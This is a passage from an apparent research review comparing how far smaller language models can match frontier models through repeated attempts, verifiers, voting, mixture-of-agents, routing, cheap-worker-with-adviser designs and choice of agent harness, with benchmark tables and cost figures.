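Most of the gain disappeared without the grading tests. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then chose answers by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the best of these methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it misses a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

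In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether it is better to use computation to train a larger model or to run a smaller one for longer. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers or to score the steps of a solution, and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Both used the same total computation, including training. The smaller model did better on easy and medium questions, but extra running time helped very little on the hardest ones.

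The more text the smaller model will generate over its lifetime, the less extra computation it can use per answer, because the computation saved in training is spread over all its answers. By Snell and colleagues' formula, it can use about 258 times its normal computation per answer if it will generate 0.16 tokens for every token it was trained on, but only about 16 times if it will generate 22. Someone choosing between two existing models saves nothing on training, so the second figure is closer to their situation. At the higher ratio, the smaller model kept its advantage only on the easier questions.

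*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a 1-billion-parameter model, using a search guided by a reward model, beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The best search method depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem, so the result is evidence about well-matched combinations on a familiar kind of mathematics.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how much repeated attempts can help. They let models retry short programming problems until an answer passed the ordinary tests, then graded that answer with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted answers were wrong more often. For several of these models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

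They also found that if an undetected bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models they tested, even when computation is free. The models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong.

### Reasoning models and agents

The models in these experiments are now old, but the gap between coverage and selection is still large in newer studies of agents. It persists even though a verifier can read the commands an agent ran and the errors it got, which provide much more evidence than a short answer does.

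In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a consumer device, 32 times on each task in two sets of command-line tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. They compared it with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. For each task, they had a model read and score the log of each attempt, then kept the attempt with the highest score.

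| Result | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Best of 32, chosen by Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Best of 32, chosen by GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Best of 32, perfect choice (coverage) | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

On TBLite, Qwen's coverage, the share of tasks that at least one of its attempts solves, is 12 points above GLM's single-attempt score. But when Qwen picks which of its attempts to submit, it scores 19 points below GLM. Having GLM pick raises the score, but the result is still worse than letting GLM do the task itself, and GLM has to read 32 logs of up to 48,000 tokens each. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen would score below GLM even if a correct attempt were picked whenever there was one.

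Two tasks show how this happens. On mlflow-register, Qwen succeeded in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes, so the attempt it chose was right about 3% of the time. GLM picked out the one success every time. On token-auth-websocket, Qwen estimated its chance of success at 88% and then failed all 32 times, while GLM solved the task in 26 of its 32 attempts.

The verifiers in this study could only read logs. A verifier that ran its own tests on the finished work might choose better. However, the comparison favors Qwen, because GLM does better in another harness. In the best of four harnesses, GLM averaged 84.2% on TBLite with one attempt, so a perfect choice among Qwen's 32 attempts would only match that score.

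Training a model for a kind of task can also reduce how much it gains from retries. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can raise a model's single-attempt score while lowering its coverage over 256 attempts. Suvarna and colleagues' figures partly fit this. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. On TBLite, it scores 13 points higher than the original in one attempt, but its coverage over 32 attempts is 84.0%, one point lower than the original's. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the training raised both the single-attempt score and coverage.

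Repeating the verifier's scoring helps only up to a point. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight models write 128 answers to each problem and then score their own answers repeatedly. Averaging the scores removes errors that vary between rounds, but not systematic errors, in which the model reliably prefers a particular wrong answer to a right one. With enough rounds, almost all of the remaining error was systematic, and accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 128. A preliminary experiment suggests that using a different model as the judge can reduce these systematic errors.

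*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a similar plateau with a trained verifier. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

Frontier models also gain from retries, and they have the same trouble choosing the right attempt. Buvanesh and colleagues cite results on Terminal-Bench 4 where allowing five attempts instead of one, and counting any success, adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% on an earlier version of the benchmark with one attempt and 92.1% when a success in any of five attempts counted. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, chose among the five, the score was 86.5%. As with harnesses, a fair comparison gives the frontier model retries too.

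### Which tasks have a cheap, sound verifier?

Formal mathematics has the best verifiers. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so repeated attempts solve every problem for which at least one attempt is correct. Someone still has to state the theorem correctly in Lean. Many puzzles are similar, because a short program can check a solution even when finding one is hard.

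Optimisation tasks can also come close, since running a program shows how fast it is. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model had to write code that was correct and faster than a reference version. Its success rate rose from 53.3% with one attempt to 99.9% with 16, though on a very small set of tasks.

Ordinary software tests are much less dependable. A benchmark's hidden tests may be thorough, but only because somebody already knows the right behaviour. In practice a developer has only the project's existing tests, which may not cover the new feature at all. Iyengar found that the basic tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, accepted 31% of the wrong programs written by GPT-4o and 1.5% of those written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model.

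Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of weak models' accepted answers are correct. That is compatible with a larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs passing the tests, because GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that most of its accepted ones are still right. Its mistakes are presumably subtler, so tests catch fewer of them. A test suite's error rate therefore has to be measured again whenever the model changes.

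Tests can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 programming-contest problems, and for 35 of the problems, some of those solutions failed the official tests. In the 20% example, a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects a third of the right ones would raise the number of cheap attempts needed from six to nine. That increase is tolerable if the rejections are random.

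Models often write unreliable checkers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models wrote to check agents' work. GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected 545 of 1,566 correct results, and Claude Opus 4.8's rejected 480. Some programs rejected every correct result for their task but accepted a wrong one, and making more attempts doesn't help with a checker like that.

Models that judge answers are the most widely usable verifiers, but usually the weakest. Iyengar tested eight model judges on answers to MATH-500. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, the model that succeeds 20% of the time could not get above 31%, however many attempts it made. Taking the majority of nine verdicts didn't help, because the judges often made the same errors. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of expert-level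 science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and taking nine verdicts instead of one added 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

Judges have similar trouble checking agents' work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier for a retail customer-service agent rejected 61% of wrong outcomes and 17% of right ones. Of the outcomes it accepted, 58% were right, compared with 40% of all outcomes. A strict verifier can do harm when there is only one attempt. Iyengar found that filtering a software agent's single repair through a model judge lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there were no other attempts to use instead.

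When answers are short, a harness can run a model several times and take the most common answer, without needing a verifier. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about decades of U.S. Treasury Bulletins, did this with up to four runs. Voting helped the weaker agents more, since the stronger ones already gave consistent answers. Essays and reports rarely match word for word, so the harness has to group them by meaning. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tried this with small models and found no gain over a single attempt on open-ended text.

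Cheap retries are most promising where answers are easy to check, as in formal proofs, puzzles, measurable optimisation and code with unusually good tests. They are also promising for some security work, since a crash can confirm a suspected flaw. For most office work, research and customer service, checking an answer well can take nearly as much skill as producing it.

### What an attempt costs

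A cheap attempt can cost far more or far less than the assumed twentieth of an expensive one. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measured agents that answer questions about data. At October 2026 list prices, a run with GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task and one with a GLM model cost $0.055, so one Astra run would pay for about 150 GLM runs. At that ratio, the price of the attempts hardly matters, and whether they can replace the Astra run depends on the verifier.

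But small models can use far more tokens. In *OckBench* (2025), which measures how efficiently models reason, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from the same family, averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. Even with a perfect verifier, the small model would need at least five attempts to reach that level, or about 22 times as many tokens. The larger model uses more parameters for each token (17 billion versus 9 billion), but by a rough count even a single attempt by the small model takes more than twice as much computation.

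## What is gained by combining several models?

When one model retries a task, it has the same gaps in its abilities each time. A model from another company may have different gaps, so a harness that calls several models could solve tasks that none of them solves reliably alone. It could also save money by using an expensive model only for the parts of a job that need one.

A group of models can show that smaller models match frontier models only if every member is a smaller model. If the group includes a frontier model, a good result means that the same quality now costs less or that the best achievable quality has risen. A group also makes more calls than a single model does, and extra calls help even when they all go to the same model, so the fairest comparison is with the group's best member on the same budget.

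### Voting and correlated errors

The simplest way to combine models is to ask them all the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three models fail on the same questions, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

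Real models fall between these cases. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) attributes each model's errors to a difficulty shared by all the models plus noise specific to that model. Under this assumption, if the shared part gives a correlation of 0.5, the three-model vote is right about 73% of the time, so even a moderate correlation removes most of the gain.

Combining a strong model with weaker ones by majority vote can lower accuracy. If a model with 90% accuracy votes with two models with 70% accuracy, and their errors are independent, the majority is right when the strong model and at least one weak model are right (0.9 × 0.91 = 81.9%), or when the strong model is wrong and both weak ones are right (0.1 × 0.49 = 4.9%). The combined accuracy is 86.8%, compared with 90% for the strong model alone.

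Voting can work better on questions with more possible answers, because two weak models that are both wrong may choose different answers, which lets the strong model break the tie. The group would reach 94.9% if the weak models never chose the same wrong answer, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the tie-break adds only about one percentage point, and the group stays below 90%. A vote among all 15 models in the study scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

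Choosing carefully which models to combine helps only a little. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models scored 88.0% on medical questions, while the best single model scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. The best combination of any size, chosen using the correct answers, had four models and scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best single model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or of similar size, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Voting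 may therefore help less as models improve.

Panels of model judges are also weakened when their members make similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) grouped judges by the similarity of their errors and removed one group at a time. On RewardBench, a test for judges, removing a single group corrected 150 of the 319 verdicts that the full panel's majority got wrong. Training the same base model twice with different random seeds did little to make the two versions' errors independent.

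Combining different models helps when they are about equally good. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of forecasts among models on questions from a forecasting tournament. With five forecasts, the best split used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a further-trained version of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Because the number of forecasts was fixed, extra attempts can't explain the advantage of mixing models. But most of these were frontier models, so the result is evidence that mixing can improve on frontier performance, not that smaller models can match it.

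Letting models discuss their answers seems to add nothing to a vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) had teams of three small models debate for three rounds, and compared the results with nine separate answers from the same models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average. Pooling votes from different small models did beat the best small model, but this doesn't show whether they can match a frontier model.

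Earlier debate experiments often lacked a comparison with repeated answers from the same models. *PACE* (2026) re-examines one such experiment, in which each call went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The mixed debate beat the average of the two models answering once. It also beat debates that used only the better of the two models in three of four set-ups.

### Merging drafts

Long answers are hard to vote on, but a model can read several drafts and combine them. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), six open-weight models each write a draft. Each model then reads all six drafts and writes a new one, and a final model, the aggregator, merges the new drafts.

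This group scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from GPT-4. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, scored 57.5%. The group had no frontier model in it, so weaker models did beat a frontier model, at least as judged by another model. But the group produced many drafts, while GPT-4o answered only once.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of mixing models from the effect of extra drafts. It used the same six models and aggregator, with one round of drafts. Merging one draft from each of the six models scored 59.1%, while merging six drafts from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the best of the six, scored 65.7%. WizardLM alone scores 53.1%. So the extra drafts and the merging account for the whole improvement, and replacing five of WizardLM's drafts with drafts from weaker models lowered the score by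 6.6 points.

The other models' variety couldn't make up for their lower quality. In regressions for three tests, each on about 70 mixtures, the quality of the drafts mattered more than their diversity. Li and colleagues also added a second model after merging 30 drafts from the first. Accuracy rose by about two points when the second model was equally good, and fell by more than 1.5 points when it was five points weaker.

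They also tried three small specialists, in general knowledge, code and mathematics, on questions drawn from all three fields. The best mixture scored 60.0%, only 0.3 points above the 59.7% from six drafts by the best all-round model. When the harness was given each question's field and took all six drafts from the matching specialist, it scored 62.7%, 3 points above the all-round model.

### Routing and cascades

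A router, usually a small model, reads each request, predicts which of the available models will do well on it and sends the request to that model. Only one model answers, so routing avoids most of the cost of voting.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods on 21 datasets with 33 models, and several of the methods, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the benchmark's average scores as 68.0 for the best single model and 71.9 for the best router. Picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have scored 73.1, and picking perfectly for every question would have scored 91.6. Good routers seem to learn which model suits which kind of question, but can't predict well which individual questions each model will get right.

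Some of the remaining gap is luck that no router could predict, since at least one of 33 models will often guess correctly. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for this noise and still finds large potential gains. A perfect router choosing among 21 models would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model at the same cost. This is an upper bound, as coverage is for repeated attempts.

In a cascade, the cheap model tries each task first, and the harness passes the task to the expensive model only if the answer fails a check. Suppose the cheap model costs 5 cents per task and solves 70% of tasks, while the expensive one costs $1 and solves 90%, including everything the cheap one can solve. With a perfect check, the cascade solves 90% at an average cost of 35 cents. If the check accepts half of the wrong answers, which is about what Iyengar found for model judges in mathematics, only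 15% of tasks reach the expensive model. It solves two thirds of those, so the cascade solves 80% of all tasks at an average cost of 20 cents.

A useful baseline for routers and cascades is to send a random share of tasks to the expensive model. In this example, random assignment at 20 cents per task would solve about 73%, so the flawed cascade is still worthwhile. Real routers and cascades don't always beat that baseline.

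### A cheap worker with a strong adviser

Within a long task, a cheap model can do the work and ask a stronger one for advice at difficult moments. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with routing and cascades. Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used no tools itself, gave advice at most four times per task.

Their harness can ask for advice before each new instruction, when progress stalls and just before the agent delivers its result. A small program named ARIA decides whether to do so. It looks at how far the task has got, whether the latest output contains an error and whether the worker has already had advice. That makes 24 possible situations, and ARIA learns from practice tasks which of them justify the price of a consultation. These are the success rates, with the cost of running the whole test set:

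| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Pro alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |
| Router (RouteLLM) | 30.0%, $25.03 | 28.0%, $21.66 | 88.3%, $9.61 |
| Cascade (AutoMix) | 52.0%, $59.68 | 22.0%, $16.51 | 97.5%, $24.98 |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
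| Advice when ARIA chooses | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |

On SWE-bench Verified, ARIA solved 48% of tasks, a large improvement over the roughly 32% that sending tasks to Pro at random would solve for the same cost. The router solved fewer tasks than random assignment would have at the router's cost (about 35%). The cascade cost more than Pro alone and solved fewer tasks. Since Pro was part of the group and no combination beat it, these results show that combining models can save money, but they don't show Flash catching up with Pro.

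The timing of the advice greatly affected success. On SWE-bench, advice at random moments came almost as often as ARIA's, but the success rate was 20 points lower. Asking at every opportunity until the four consultations ran out gave a success rate of 34.0%. If the coordinating model chose when to ask for help, it asked less than once every two tasks, mostly in the final third of the run, and the success rate was 29.3%. Cheap models seem to be bad at recognizing when they need help, which also limits cascades.

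The best time to consult another model depends on the task. On SWE-bench, more than half of ARIA's consultations came just before delivery, while on the customer-service tasks 82% came in the middle. ARIA learned when to consult from separate tasks in the same benchmarks, so, like a tailored harness, it benefits when tasks are similar. On Terminal-Bench, where the tasks vary more, it only tied with a simple fixed schedule.

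In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench, the main problem was that Flash didn't act on relevant advice it had received.

Anthropic sells a version of this design in which the worker model decides when to ask for advice. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 with advice from Opus 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on a set of software repairs than Sonnet alone, and cost 11.9% less. The two runs also had different prompts and reasoning settings, so the adviser may not explain all the difference. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, advice from Opus raised the smaller Haiku 4.5's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. This was 29% lower than the score of Sonnet alone, but Haiku with advice cost 85% less.

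The adviser can also be the small model. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the failures of a financial research agent that already led the FrontierFinance leaderboard. The model's advice raised the agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%, slightly above the 55.9% that Claude Fable 5.1 scored in the benchmark's open harness. The adviser supplied knowledge of that one agent's habitual mistakes, much as a tailored prompt would.

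### Alternating models and searching with them

XBOW, a company whose agents look for security flaws in websites, found a way to combine models without making extra calls. Its *Agents Built From Alloys* describes an agent that takes up to 80 steps in a single conversation. At each step, the harness randomly picks one of two models to choose the next action. The harness doesn't tell either model about the other, so each treats the whole history as its own work.

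The idea is that finding a flaw may take several insights, some of which come more easily to one model and some to the other. XBOW counted a task as solved if either of two agents solved it:

| First agent | Second agent | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% |
| Alternating | Alternating | 68.8% |

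This is some of the clearest evidence that using different models can itself help. Running one agent of each kind was no better than running two Sonnet agents, so the gain of 11 points came from combining the models within a run. Pairs from the same company performed only at the average of their members, and a much weaker partner could lower the result. Both models in the table were among the best available in 2025, so alternating between them raised the best performance available on this task. XBOW expects little benefit on tasks where progress is steady and doesn't depend on occasional insights.

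Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, combines alternation with repeated attempts. Its method, AB-MCTS, builds a tree of candidate solutions. At each step it either starts a new solution or refines an existing one, based on how promising each option's scores are so far. It chooses partly at random, so it still tries options with few scores. In *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), Misaki, Inoue and colleagues tested it on programming contests with one model at a time. With up to 128 calls to GPT-4o or 512 to DeepSeek-V3, it beat the same number of independent attempts.

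The multi-model version of AB-MCTS also chooses which model to call, gradually favouring whichever does best on the current problem. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a test on 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The models had to write a program that transformed each puzzle's examples correctly, and the share of examples each program got right guided the search. With 250 calls per puzzle, independent attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles. AB-MCTS with o4-mini alone reached 27.5%, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 raised this to just over 30%.

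Better search therefore accounts for 4.5 points, and the extra models for about three points, or roughly four puzzles. In one case, the other two models turned a wrong draft by o4-mini into a correct solution. But these figures measure coverage, and the three-model version scored 19.2% when the harness had to choose two answers to submit. Sakana AI describes all three as frontier models, so here too the combination improved on frontier models.

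### Models trained to direct other models

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models that the company later trained to coordinate a pool of models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu is a router that can choose a different model at every turn. Sakana ran each pool model several times on a large set of questions, trained Fugu to favour those that did best, and then tuned it on complete tasks. Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps that gives each step's instructions, the model to use and the earlier results that model may see.

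Fugu Ultra scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 69.2 for Opus 4.8, the best model in its pool on that benchmark. It scored 82.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 78.2 for GPT-5.5, and 50.0 on the broad exam Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 49.8 for Opus. The simpler Fugu scored 80.2 on Terminal-Bench by using GPT-5.5 for much of the work and switching to Opus at difficult points in debugging, but it scored 59.0 on SWE-bench Pro, ten points below Opus.

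Most of the pool members' scores came from their own developers, so the harnesses differed. Fugu Ultra could also use several models per task. In one experiment, every system used the same harness and made 123 attempts to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu Ultra's average error was 0.9774, and the best single model's was 0.9781. Repeated runs differed by more than this gap, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

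Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* also reports that Fugu Ultra performs on par with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which was in its pool of models. If so, combining models just behind the frontier was enough to match it. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports that early users were less impressed. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu Ultra very slow and its results worse than Fable's in practice, though several users rated it well for reviewing code.

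Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (September 2026) describes newer systems that rely more on open-weight models. Fugu Max costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and led similarly priced models on six benchmarks, one of them Sakana's own. Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3 on Chartography, a test of reading charts, against 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5. The pool of models it draws on excluded Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which makes it the best candidate so far for a group that beats frontier models without containing one. But Sakana doesn't name the models in the pool. It also gives no score for the best of them with the same number of calls, so readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from combining different models and how much from extra computation.

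## How much do scores and costs depend on the harness?

A single agent score can't show how much the model and the harness each contributed. To find out, researchers run each model in each harness and compare the results. Some conclude that the model explains nearly all the variation in results and others that the harness does, mainly because they tested different models and harnesses.

### Separating the model from the harness

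Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal harness never retried or checked anything. The improved one trimmed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full one also made the model check its work, and it could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. These are the percentages solved, averaged over two runs:

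| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The harnesses' averages, at the bottom, differ by ten points, while the models' averages, on the right, differ by less than two. GLM-5.1's average is close to the overall average, and the full harness's average is 5.1 points above it, so if the two effects simply added up, GLM-5.1 would score 63.2 in the full harness. It actually scored 65.5. The extra 2.3 points are the interaction, which is what a particular pairing gains or loses beyond the two separate effects. Because of such interactions, each model comes first in a different harness.

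These effects can be expressed as shares of the total variation in the nine scores, which is the sum of their squared distances from the overall average. The total splits exactly into a model part (3% here), a harness part (87.5%) and an interaction part (9.5%). With so few runs, some of the interaction is just luck, so *MedicalHarness* (2026) counts the variation between repeated runs as a fourth part.

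Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and designed harnesses that differed widely, so the harness was likely from the start to account for a large share of the variation in results. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength, and they don't expect the same ratio elsewhere.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *ShellBench*. They wrote 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and ran 12 models on them in five harnesses. Among the 11 models that ran in all five, the choice of model explains 95.7% of the variation. These models' average pass rates range from 18.8% to 62.5%, so any harness effect looks small compared with the differences between models.

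When Koc and colleagues kept only the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6%. Repeating the calculation with only the top three (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol) lowers it to about 2%. All three calculations use the same tasks, harnesses and runs, but the top three models' average scores are within 1.1 points of each other, so the choice among them has almost no effect on the score.

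Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, compared three open-weight models, each small enough for a single data-centre chip, in six very different harnesses. The shares for their grid, calculated the same way, complete this comparison:

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, 11 models, 5 harnesses | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Same, five best models | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
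| Same, three best models | 2% | 55% | 43% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 3 models, 6 harnesses | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models, 3 harnesses | 3% | 87.5% | 9.5% |

The harness can account for a large share of the variation in scores even when the scores differ by only a few points. The 15 scores from the top three models in ShellBench span only 12 points from lowest to highest, compared with 46 points in Zhao and colleagues' grid.

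### Why some harness effects are so large

Zhao and colleagues gave each pairing of model and harness one attempt at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, solved 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in AutoCodeRover, a difference of 44 points. The other two models' scores varied by 28 and 37 points.

Part of the reason is that the harnesses work so differently. Four of them let the model choose its own actions in a loop, whereas AutoCodeRover and Agentless lead it through set phases. The researchers also ran those two without some of their usual tests. But SWE-agent uses a loop, and Qwen3-Coder-Next still solved only 22 tasks in it, while GLM-4.7-Flash solved 51. Qwen and SWE-agent are both good, but they worked badly together. In 95% of its failed runs there, Qwen got stuck or used up its budget.

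Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found far smaller effects with newer models. They ran five models, from Qwen3.8-27B to Claude Opus 5.5, on 100 programming and command-line tasks. One of their four harnesses had no system prompt and offered little besides a shell, and the models solved about as many tasks with it as with Claude Code or Codex. Park and colleagues explain that recent models can combine shell commands or write a script when they have no special tools. However, all four harnesses used a loop, so they also differed less from one another than Zhao and colleagues' harnesses did.

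Small size alone doesn't seem to make a model sensitive to its harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also has 3 billion active parameters, solved 67% to 72% of 445 software repair tasks in each of three widely used harnesses. Its newer training and the choice of harnesses probably both helped.

That study also measured how much scores change by chance. It ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. With 45 tasks, a comparison would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, so many published harness gains could be due to chance.

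The harness did affect scores for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but by less than two points on the larger set.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and even the 8-point gap was barely distinguishable from chance.

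By contrast, *How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concludes that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. It also finds that some harnesses suit some models better than others. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, where the choice of harness changes scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

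The Terminal-Bench result warrants caution because picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain, whether the scores are for models or harnesses. The LessWrong post *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings: luck or skill* also found that the difference between neighbouring entries was small enough to be noise in 24 of 25 pairs.

Time limits can also make a harness look less capable than it is. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, moving an OpenAI model from Codex to another harness, Terminus-2, lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap. So the model could solve those tasks in Terminus-2 but ran out of time, and a user who can wait would see a much smaller drop.

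A benchmark's grading can also favour a harness. One ShellBench task asks the agent to choose a restaurant and name the files behind its choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose correctly, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the right files. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues regraded all the tasks without the criteria on naming sources and handling outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first among the harnesses. Tests of finished code usually don't penalise such habits, which may be why harnesses mattered less in the programming studies with recent models.

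Switching between mainstream harnesses usually changes a recent model's score by less than ten points. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 6.2 points in ShellBench and 8.6 in *OfficePrism* (2026), which tested ten models in five harnesses on business tasks. Some of that gap is due to chance. Some models vary much more or less. In PolyWorkBench, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8's score varied by 22.5 points across four harnesses and GLM-5.1's by less than one.

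The best harness for one job may not be the best for another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 pairings of models and harnesses on three benchmarks. Both the ranking of the models and the best harness for each model changed with the benchmark.

Switching harnesses for a gain of a few points will rarely bring a much smaller model up to the frontier. But small differences between off-the-shelf harnesses don't rule out larger gains from tailoring a harness to one repetitive job, which none of these studies tried. The Carnegie Mellon researchers raised Gemma's average by 49 points that way.

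### Do models do best in their own developer's harness?

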